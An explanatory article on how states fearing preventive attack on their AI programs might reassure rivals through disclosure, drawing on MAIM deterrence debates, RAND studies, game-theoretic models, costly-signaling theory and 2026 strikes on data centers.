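# Reassurance through transparency by states fearing preventive attack on their AI programs

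## Why a state might be attacked over its AI program

Reassurance through transparency is a strategy in which a state that fears an attack on its artificial intelligence (AI) program deliberately releases facts about the program, such as its size and purpose, in the hope of making a rival less afraid. It works if the rival judges that leaving the state alone is safer than attacking it. But a true account of the program may frighten the rival more than rumor did, and may also reveal targets. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear programs. Since 2025, a small literature, much of it from the American research organization RAND, has dealt with the danger of attacks on AI programs.

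The attacks at issue are preventive, meaning that a state uses force, sabotage or a cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming a greater threat later. In a preemptive attack, a state acts to counter an attack it thinks is imminent. Writers on AI often say "preemptive" when they mean "preventive". The difference matters for disclosure because a government considering a preventive attack usually has time to look at evidence and change its mind.

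An advanced AI program offers many targets. It depends on compute, the specialized chips and processing that developers use to train and run models. Most of those chips sit in large data centers. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller adds chip foundries, power supply, researchers and even investors to the list of targets. The means of attack he names include missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats and psychological warfare. States have used or considered nearly all of these against rivals' nuclear programs.

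### What a rival might fear

Most of the fear is about what AI may become. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. Superintelligence would vastly exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The worst case for a rival is that a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, says that even nuclear-armed adversaries could not put up significant resistance to a state in this position. States are usually expected to get there by automating AI research. Once AI systems do that research without human help, a lead of a few months could widen very quickly, and the leader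 could then design new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this process an "intelligence recursion". They add that promises would not help much, and that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Other states may also fear that a state will lose control of its AI. People would oversee very little of what the machines did during a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies of the state running it would have reason for alarm. A rival with this fear would be reassured by evidence about safety precautions, or evidence that no recursion is under way, but not by evidence of good intentions.

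A rival could also fear a slower defeat. Mueller's chapter lists powers that enthusiasts attribute to AGI, including the ability to manipulate other countries' politics and explosive economic growth that would permanently shift the distribution of power between states. A government that expected this might conclude that its bargaining position would only get worse, even if it never faced an invasion.

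### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on these fears. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their theory is partly a prediction. They argued that great powers would not let a rival pursue sole possession of superintelligence and would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical damage to data centers. States that expected this response would hesitate to make the attempt.

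The threat works only if AI projects are easy to damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that they are. Frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily. Security at most AI laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation for an attack, MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it matures. The fear of disruption can deter a state even if the attacker admits nothing and nobody can prove who was responsible.

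Proponents of the thesis also recommend that states discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, set out a ladder of escalating responses, and adopt shared transparency and verification measures. Verification means checking a claim by methods that the state making it does not fully control. Their examples are checking where AI chips are located and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. They also advise states against hardening their projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. Under this scheme, a rival is supposed to be reassured because it can see the program and could still stop it, which asks a lot of the state providing the reassurance.

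### Doubts about the threat

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, answered in March 2025 that the threat was not believable. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. Worst of all, each government would watch the other for ambiguous signs of danger, which could create what the three analysts called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

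Hendrycks and Khoja reply that there is a threshold, namely a large fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI on its own. They say that in most projections this process takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also note that deterrence has often worked with vague lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and the grid has stayed up. They accept that misjudgment and poor visibility are dangers, but blame them on the race for superintelligence rather than on MAIM.

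That last reply considerably weakens its own side's case. If poor visibility drives states toward early or mistaken attacks whatever doctrine they adopt, then a threat of sabotage does not solve the problem, but better information might. That information may be hard to get. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on nations observing one another's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. The two camps are also partly addressing different questions about the number of targets. An attacker who could delay one leading project might still be unable to cripple a whole national industry, and nobody knows which of these a frightened government would settle for.

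In a chapter on AGI and nuclear retaliation, the political scientist James Fearon questions a deeper premise, that AGI would let its owner stop worrying about such retaliation. To do so, AGI would have to make possible either a strike that destroyed all of an adversary's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defense against them. The strike would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, while the defender added decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since nuclear bombs can also arrive by undersea vehicle or in a smuggler's cargo. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. A rival made enormously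 rich by AGI would be no better placed to conquer a nuclear-armed state than the United States is to conquer North Korea.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They mention advanced missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, but they do not explain how any of these would stop a smuggled nuclear bomb. Fearon's argument is more convincing, at least for states with well-protected nuclear forces. It is much less reassuring for states without them. It also does not rule out dangers short of conquest, because even a modest improvement in one side's ability to strike first could set off a costly and dangerous arms race.

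### When an attack becomes likely

Burdette and Demelash ask under what conditions a government would actually attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which their answer rests:

- the character of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival appears, counting extreme demands that the rival might make once it is stronger

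A state's incentive to attack depends largely on how fast AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a state that has fallen behind can expect to catch up and has little reason to gamble on force. Waiting looks worse if AI improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly. The losses an attacker could suffer discourage an attack, especially where it could escalate to general war.

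Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Both their working paper and the revised study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, find that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is relatively more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. In MAIM, by contrast, the laggard sabotages the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the state that is catching up has at least as much reason as the leader to worry about an attack, and so at least as much reason to consider reassuring its rival.

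The risk of attack depends on what leaders believe. According to the passage Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders who thought force could keep them from being at the mercy of their enemies, without starting a general war, "might roll the iron dice". Mueller agrees that beliefs matter more for stability than the technology's actual pace. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government that doesn't accept his argument may still attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential, though he admits that companies seeking investment have every incentive to oversell it and are heard much more widely than the government.

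### The position in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States leads China in the most capable models by a matter of months. Neither government appears to think a decisive moment is near. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, Mazarr writes, while most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The use of force has nonetheless entered public debate. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, urged the US government to study espionage, cyber operations and military strikes as ways to keep China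 from reaching AGI first.

Data centers have already been attacked in wartime. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. In July its Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), and satellite images supported Iranian claims of a strike. In September, Tangermann reported lasting losses of customer data (*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

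These were wartime attacks, and Iran did not present them as an effort to stop anyone from building a better model. The Guards described the July strike as a response to American strikes on the construction site of an Iranian nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, describes the danger to data centers as part of a wider Iranian strategy of inflicting economic pain. But a data center's use can evidently also be a reason to attack it. According to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026), Iran said it was targeting the Bahrain hub because Amazon supported the US military's use of AI on its platform.

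### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller's chapter sorts the options of a state that fears a preventive attack into three approaches: protect, threaten and reassure.

A state can protect its AI program by making an attack look unlikely to succeed. It can conceal sites, defend and harden them, or make the program resilient, meaning able to survive an attack or recover from it quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose putting resilience near the center of American policy. Protection costs money up front and can slow the program. It may also achieve little if a few weak points remain, since the attacker chooses where to strike.

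A state can try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. American and Chinese nuclear forces probably deter large, open attacks on either country's AI industry, but they are much less effective against sabotage that nobody can trace or that is too small to justify a dangerous response. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing the AI race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker program to ruin a stronger one.

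Reassurance works by making the choice not to attack more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose government went into a disastrous war because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. The measures he lists for this include transparency that would allay suspicion of American ambitions, joint AI development, and the deliberate acceptance of vulnerability. Mazarr would combine transparency with formal promises by Washington and Beijing not to attack each other's AI progress, although he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to settle the matter.

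Mueller is cautious about how much reassurance can achieve between the United States and China at present, and expects it to work better with other countries. Reputations change slowly, and a suspicious audience can nearly always find some action or remark that fits what it already believes. Rewards for restraint are also hard to make credible, because a state can withdraw them later. Reassurance conflicts with protection too, since a state cannot make its program as safe as possible from attack while leaving it exposed to calm a rival. Mueller warns that openness about how the state develops the technology may reduce the rival's hostility but increase its capacity to attack.

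## How a disclosure changes a rival's decision to attack

A disclosure, whether to the public, to a rival or to an inspector, can prevent an attack only by changing something that the rival weighs when it decides whether to attack. A simple rule shows what those things are. Suppose that the rival attacks if

q × s × L > c

Here q is the rival's estimate of the probability that the program will become a grave threat, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss the rival fears, and c is what the rival would lose by attacking, including through any retaliation. The left side is the loss the rival expects to avoid by attacking. The rule and the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real government. Let L be 100 and c be 12.

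| What the state does | q | s | q × s × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the program secret | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Attack |
| Discloses, and the rival believes it | 0.15 | 0.7 | 10.5 | Peace |
| Discloses, and the rival does not believe it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 | Attack |
| Shows that the program would survive an attack | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8 | Peace |

Under secrecy, the rival sees a 30 percent chance of a grave threat and a 50 percent chance that an attack would stop it. Disclosure raises the chance that an attack succeeds to 70 percent, because facts about a program also help an attacker find and damage it. If the rival believes the disclosure, its estimate of the threat halves, to 15 percent, which outweighs the better odds of success. If it doesn't, the state has made an attack easier without reassuring the rival. Showing that the program is resilient makes the rival worry more, since a sturdy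 program looks more likely to reach its goal, but it also lowers the chance of a successful attack so much that attacking isn't worthwhile.

Dividing both sides of the rule by s × L shows that the rival holds back only if q is below c / (s × L). That threshold is 12/50, or 0.24, under secrecy, and falls to 12/70, or about 0.17, once s rises to 0.7. The state therefore has to cut the rival's estimate by more than two fifths, from 0.3 to below 0.17. A disclosure that lowered it to 0.2 would fail, because 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 is 14, which is more than c. The same estimate would have been low enough to prevent an attack if s had stayed at 0.5. If the program were resilient and s were 0.2, the rival would hold back at any estimate below 0.6.

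A state has much less to lose by disclosing if it already expects an attack than if secrecy is protecting it. Which situation it is in depends on the rival's cost of attacking, c. With c at 12, the rival was going to attack the secret program anyway, so a disclosure that the rival doesn't believe only makes the attack more likely to succeed. If c were 18, secrecy would have kept the peace, and the same disclosure would start a war.

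Low-cost attacks are harder to prevent. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that if attacking costs very little, a rival has little reason to hold back even when its chance of success is minuscule. Some attacks on AI targets would need only a small investment. If a cyberattack cost 2 instead of 12, the rival would attack in every row of the table, even the one with the resilient program.

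The feared loss, L, matters just as much. James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons limit what AGI could do to a nuclear-armed state. If the rival's leaders accept his argument, L might be 50 instead of 100. The largest figure in the table would then be 10.5, and the rival would not attack, whatever the state disclosed.

### Timing, partial damage and misperception

The rule assumes that a government must either attack now or give up the option. A real government can wait, gather evidence and attack later, and it has good reason to wait as long as s stays about the same. But if a disclosed construction schedule shows that the program will soon move to hardened sites, the government may attack before the move, at a level of suspicion it would otherwise have tolerated.

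An attack may also delay a program without ending it. If the rival expects an attack to prevent only a quarter of the feared loss, the figure for the secret program falls from 15 to 3.75 and the attack no longer looks worthwhile. But a delay may be enough for a rival that expects to catch up soon.

The rule assumes that a reassuring act lowers q, and its most serious omission is that the rival may misread the act. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

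A rival may also disagree with the disclosing state about what counts as its AI program. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Chinese military researchers repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power. A government that disclosed everything about its own AI projects might not reassure a rival that was mainly watching companies.

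### Missing information and promises that may not last

Wars are expensive, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate or conceal them. Another is that a state may be unable to guarantee its future behavior. It can promise to behave well after it has grown stronger, but its rival has to consider whether it will still want to keep that promise then.

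Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) focuses on the second answer. As Patell and Guest note, it is a standard demonstration that a shift in power can lead to war even when the states have complete information.

A small, similar example shows why. Two states have something worth 100 to divide this year and another 100 to divide next year. If they fight now, the rival has a 70 percent chance of winning everything in both years, and each side loses 20 in the war. Fighting is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to the rival and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to the other state. Both would prefer a peaceful split that gives the rival 130 and the other state 70.

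But suppose AI will make the other state so strong by next year that the rival would have only a 10 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10 to the rival, so it would not fight, and the other state could keep the whole 100. Even if the other state hands over everything this year, the rival gets only 100 by waiting, against 120 by attacking now, so it attacks. Both governments know every number in the example, so there is nothing left to disclose. Peace would require the other state to promise to hand over at least 20 next year, and it would have no reason to keep that promise.

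Patell and Guest describe two ways in which advanced AI makes such promises harder to believe. If the United States wanted to show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, its conduct today, while other powers constrain it, might reveal little about what it would do without those constraints. A financial penalty that looks large now might also look trivial after rapid AI-driven growth. Standard models of signaling assume that a state's character stays fixed, but new leaders take office, existing ones change their aims, and a rival may expect overwhelming power to corrupt them.

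They are more hopeful about an uncertain rival, which may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. In the rule, q is the product of the probabilities the rival assigns to these three claims. If those are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, each assuming that the previous claims hold, q is 0.3. To bring q below 0.17, the United States has to get the probability of hostile use below about 0.29. If the rival were certain of the first two claims, the United States would have to get it below 0.17.

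Some disclosures can therefore help even when promises are worthless. If a state shows that its program is small or far from the dangerous threshold, its rival has less reason to think the state is on track to cross it, and doesn't have to trust the state's intentions. But a state that is far from the threshold in March may be much nearer in September, so one disclosure would not be enough. Patell and Guest point out that restraint may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then.

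The two problems also overlap, because a public statement that informs a rival about a state's intentions can make it embarrassing for the state to act differently later. But this would restrain the state only if the embarrassment outweighed the gains from domination, which is doubtful.

### Kreps on the danger of ambiguity

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks missing information is the main danger. In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the riskiest period is before AGI arrives, when governments are deeply unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and limits. She builds on the security dilemma, the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that what one state does to protect itself can make others feel less safe. A state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, and it may decide that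 striking early is safer than waiting.

Kreps expects AI to make this worse because outsiders have little to count. Satellites can photograph missiles, but they reveal little about progress in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Companies also do much of the leading work, and their timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments. She compares the situation to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

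She concludes that fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, secret progress. She proposes moderate openness, in which governments and competing companies would see published test results, the scale of training runs and descriptions of new models, while designs and training data could stay secret. She also hopes that AGI would later help governments foresee how a crisis might escalate. She admits that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She therefore suggests small steps that others can verify.

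Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume, argues that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and that the pace makes international crises likely. The editors ask whether competitive pressure would also make transparency less likely. If so, a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period but leave states knowing less about each other's programs during it.

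Ambiguity may also make a government less likely to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty about AGI might make pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. The Cuban crisis also fits Kreps's argument only partly, because it began when American reconnaissance photographs confirmed a suspicion about Soviet missiles.

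### When the truth is worse than the guess

Suppose a rival puts q at 0.2 while a program is secret. With s at 0.5, the left side of the rule is 10, and the rival does not attack. The state then opens its laboratories, and the rival learns that the program is much further along than it had thought. If q rises to 0.5 and s to 0.7, the left side rises to 35, and the rival attacks because it believed an honest disclosure.

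Not every state can escape this by having a harmless program. If two of ten programs that look the same from outside are dangerous, a rival whose estimates are right on average puts q at 0.2 for each and attacks none. If all ten open up completely, it attacks the two dangerous ones, since q for each rises to 1 and 1 × 0.7 × 100 is 70. But if three of the ten are dangerous, q is 0.3 under secrecy and the rival attacks all ten, while full openness would spare seven. Openness therefore reduces attacks by a rival that would attack under secrecy, and increases attacks by one that would not.

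Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar reversal in a model of two players racing to deploy AGI. The model does not include attacks. Each player chooses when to deploy a system that might cause a catastrophe, which would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying first with deploying second.

If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so once the prize exceeds I/π, where I is the cost of deploying and π is the probability that the system is safe. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where D is the loss from a catastrophe. With I at 10, π at 0.5 and D at 100, these thresholds are 20 and 120. For any prize between them, each player races to deploy even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range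 the "suicide region".

Reliable monitoring helps early in an AI race. A leader that can confirm its rival is far behind has no reason to rush, so it can put safety first. Near the end, monitoring can make the race more dangerous, because a player that learns its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. A government that desperate would presumably consider sabotage too, although the model doesn't test this.

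Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, which makes coming second less frightening. An equal split removes the reason to hurry. But the winner would have to hand over the share after it had won, when perhaps nobody could force it to. This is another case of the commitment problem, which monitoring alone does not solve.

Evidence about safety could also help. In Tan's model, a player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference in safety. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and the rival's at 0.4, that reason is worth 10. This cancels the cost of deploying in the example above, so the player would race for any prize, however small. A rival that could show its precautions were equally good would remove this motive without revealing how far it had got.

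### Models and games of the AI race

RAND's formal models suggest that information alone will often not be enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the incentives worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition can make cooperation easier in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma by letting each player punish the other for defecting.

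In the basic game, disclosure does little to change a rival's decision, because a rival that is better off sabotaging whatever the other side does is also better off sabotaging whatever the other side reveals. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Evidence of shared danger may therefore be more useful than evidence of one state's restraint.

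Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a compatible result in an earlier RAND model. Two countries choose at the same time whether to keep a baseline pace or to go faster and put less effort into reducing risk. They tend to accelerate if the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste. If the risks look larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model leaves out sabotage and gives both countries the same information and view of the risks, so it can't show what happens when one country corrects the other's mistaken fear. It does suggest that agreement about the dangers would matter.

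Tan disagrees. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race, because the race is already under way and the risk is the same whoever deploys, so holding back protects nobody. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can still choose the baseline pace, and would then develop a less risky form of AGI if it came first. It is unclear which model better describes the real race, but shared evidence of danger should help more before both sides are committed to a sprint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further than any of the RAND models and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each country.

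Two officials could read the same disclosure and disagree about whether to act on it because they hold different beliefs about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which human players considered how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

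Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another strategy game, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Players don't have to live with a real war, so force probably seems less dangerous to them than it would to a real government. Still, a leader that proved how far ahead it was would give these players the information that sometimes made them attack.

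## What makes a disclosure believable

A government will say its AI program is peaceful whether or not it plans to dominate its rivals, so a rival learns very little from the statement. Such a statement is cheap talk, meaning that it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

Patell and Guest think that consistent diplomatic statements over a long period would give a rival some evidence, though noisy, of what American officials want. Regular meetings would also help those officials learn whether their assurances were working, which they might otherwise discover too late. But a rival that fears for its survival will want more than verbal assurances.

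A state may reassure its rivals more effectively with a costly signal, an act that reveals its intentions because a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating it. An honest state need not lose much, or anything, by sending the signal. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a signal's credibility comes from its net cost to a dishonest state that might copy it.

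### A worked example

Suppose that a rival will attack a state unless that state gives a certain signal. Avoiding the attack is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 30 to an aggressive one, which also gains the chance to finish its program and dominate others.

| Signal | Peaceful state's net gain | Aggressive state's net gain | Who gives the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 30 − 8 = 22 | Both |
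| Paying 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Only the aggressive state |
| Accepting an inspection | 10 − 6 = 4 | 30 − 40 = −10 | Only the peaceful state |

If each state loses 8 by sending the signal, both send it and the rival learns nothing. Raising the loss to 20 makes matters worse, because the peaceful state stops sending the signal, which then becomes a sign of bad intentions. No other loss that is equal for both states would help. Both would send the signal if the loss were below 10, only the aggressive state would if it were between 10 and 30, and neither would if it were above 30.

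The inspection works because the aggressive state loses more from it than the peaceful state does. The peaceful state loses 6 in secrets that have nothing to do with aggression, while the aggressive state loses 40 because the inspectors expose its hidden work. Disclosure is persuasive when it would harm a lying state more than an honest one, by enough to outweigh the liar's greater desire to be left alone. Publishing the number of chips in a country's data centers fails this test if nobody can count the chips, since a false number is as easy to publish as a true one.

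The inspectors also have to be likely to find hidden work. If they had only a 50 percent chance of finding it, the aggressive state would expect to lose about 20 and would take the risk. Deterring it would require a chance of more than about 75 percent. Passing a weaker inspection would still be some evidence that a state isn't aggressive. If three states in ten are aggressive and inspectors catch half of those, a state that passes has about an 18 percent chance of being aggressive, down from 30 percent. That would still be slightly too high for a rival that needed the figure to be below 17 percent, as in one of the earlier examples.

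### When silence is evidence of guilt

In the worked example, only the aggressive state refuses the inspection, so refusing reveals that a state is aggressive. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a more general result, known as unraveling, while studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

Suppose five states have AI programs with a 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent chance of becoming a grave threat. A rival knows these figures but not which program each belongs to, so it assumes the average, 30 percent, for every program whose state discloses nothing. The state with the safest program can lower the rival's estimate by proving that its figure is 10. The average for the remaining four then rises to 35, which gives the state at 20 a reason to disclose too. That raises the average to 40, which leads the state at 30 to disclose, and then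 to 45, which leads the state at 40 to do the same. Only the state with the most dangerous program discloses nothing, so the rival can infer that its figure is 50.

This reasoning works only if the rival can check what a state discloses and is sure that the state has the facts. A government may not know how far its private companies have got. Disclosure must also do little or no harm to an honest state, which is hard to achieve for AI. Patell and Guest note that American developers may want to keep information secret to avoid teaching adversaries how to build more capable systems. If the peaceful state in the worked example stood to lose 12 in secrets instead of 6, it would refuse the inspection too, and the rival could conclude nothing from a refusal.

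When some honest states open up and others can't, silence becomes more suspicious, but it still doesn't prove that a program is dangerous. In the earlier example of ten programs, two of them dangerous, the rival attacked none as long as all ten stayed secret. Suppose three harmless programs open up, perhaps because domestic law requires it. Two of the seven that remain secret are dangerous, so the rival's estimate for each rises to about 0.29. Its expected loss from leaving each one alone rises to about 14, more than the 12 it would lose by attacking. It therefore attacks all seven, five of which are harmless. Easier ways for honest states to open up would reduce this danger, because fewer of them would need to stay silent.

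### Four kinds of cost

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could make commitments more credible by tying their own hands (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) contrasted this with sinking costs, which a state incurs at the outset. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) added two more kinds of cost and sorted all four by when the state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does afterward.

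| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk | Now | None | Money already spent on making AI models refuse to help with an attack |
| Installment | Later | None | A binding commitment to fund that research every year |
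| Reducible | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | AI chips placed in another country, which can seize them if the state breaks its word |

Most real signals combine more than one type of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, Quek counts the construction as a sunk cost and the upkeep as an installment cost. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive now but reduces a state's losses in a war, making its threat to fight more believable. To reassure a rival, a state instead needs a cost that it recovers by keeping the peace.

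In December 2017 Quek tried out the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. Their average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
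|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only if the cost was reducible. Quek suggests that people found it natural for the threatening country to want its money back. Even a large installment cost produced no statistically clear improvement over a free threat, perhaps because people discount future payments. The experiment tested threats by imaginary countries, so it is only indirect evidence about assurances.

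### How a state could demonstrate restraint

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to a difficult case. They ask how the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They call this policy "restraint".

The two obstacles described earlier are the power-shift problem, in which a state outgrows its constraints, and the type-shift problem, in which its intentions change.

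In the model, a state developing AI is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state first chooses a signal. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, which reduces each side's payoff by c. If the rival doesn't attack, the state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive state gains V by using it, and a restrained state gains nothing.

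Sunk costs can't separate restrained states from aggressive ones. A restrained state would pay up to c to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would pay up to V + c, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. With the worked example's values of c = 10 and V = 20, those limits are 10 and 30. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the restrained one. Paying also doesn't reduce the aggressive state's incentive to dominate, since it can't recover the money whatever it does. Installment costs fail to separate the two types for the same reason.

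Tying hands can reassure a rival without revealing whether the state is aggressive. If the penalty for using the advantage is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state won't use it, so the rival has no reason to attack. If the penalty is smaller, an aggressive state would make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

A large enough penalty would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state that breaks a promise in their later dealings with it, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think the country's reputation would still suffer, because it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully. They doubt this penalty would be large enough by itself.

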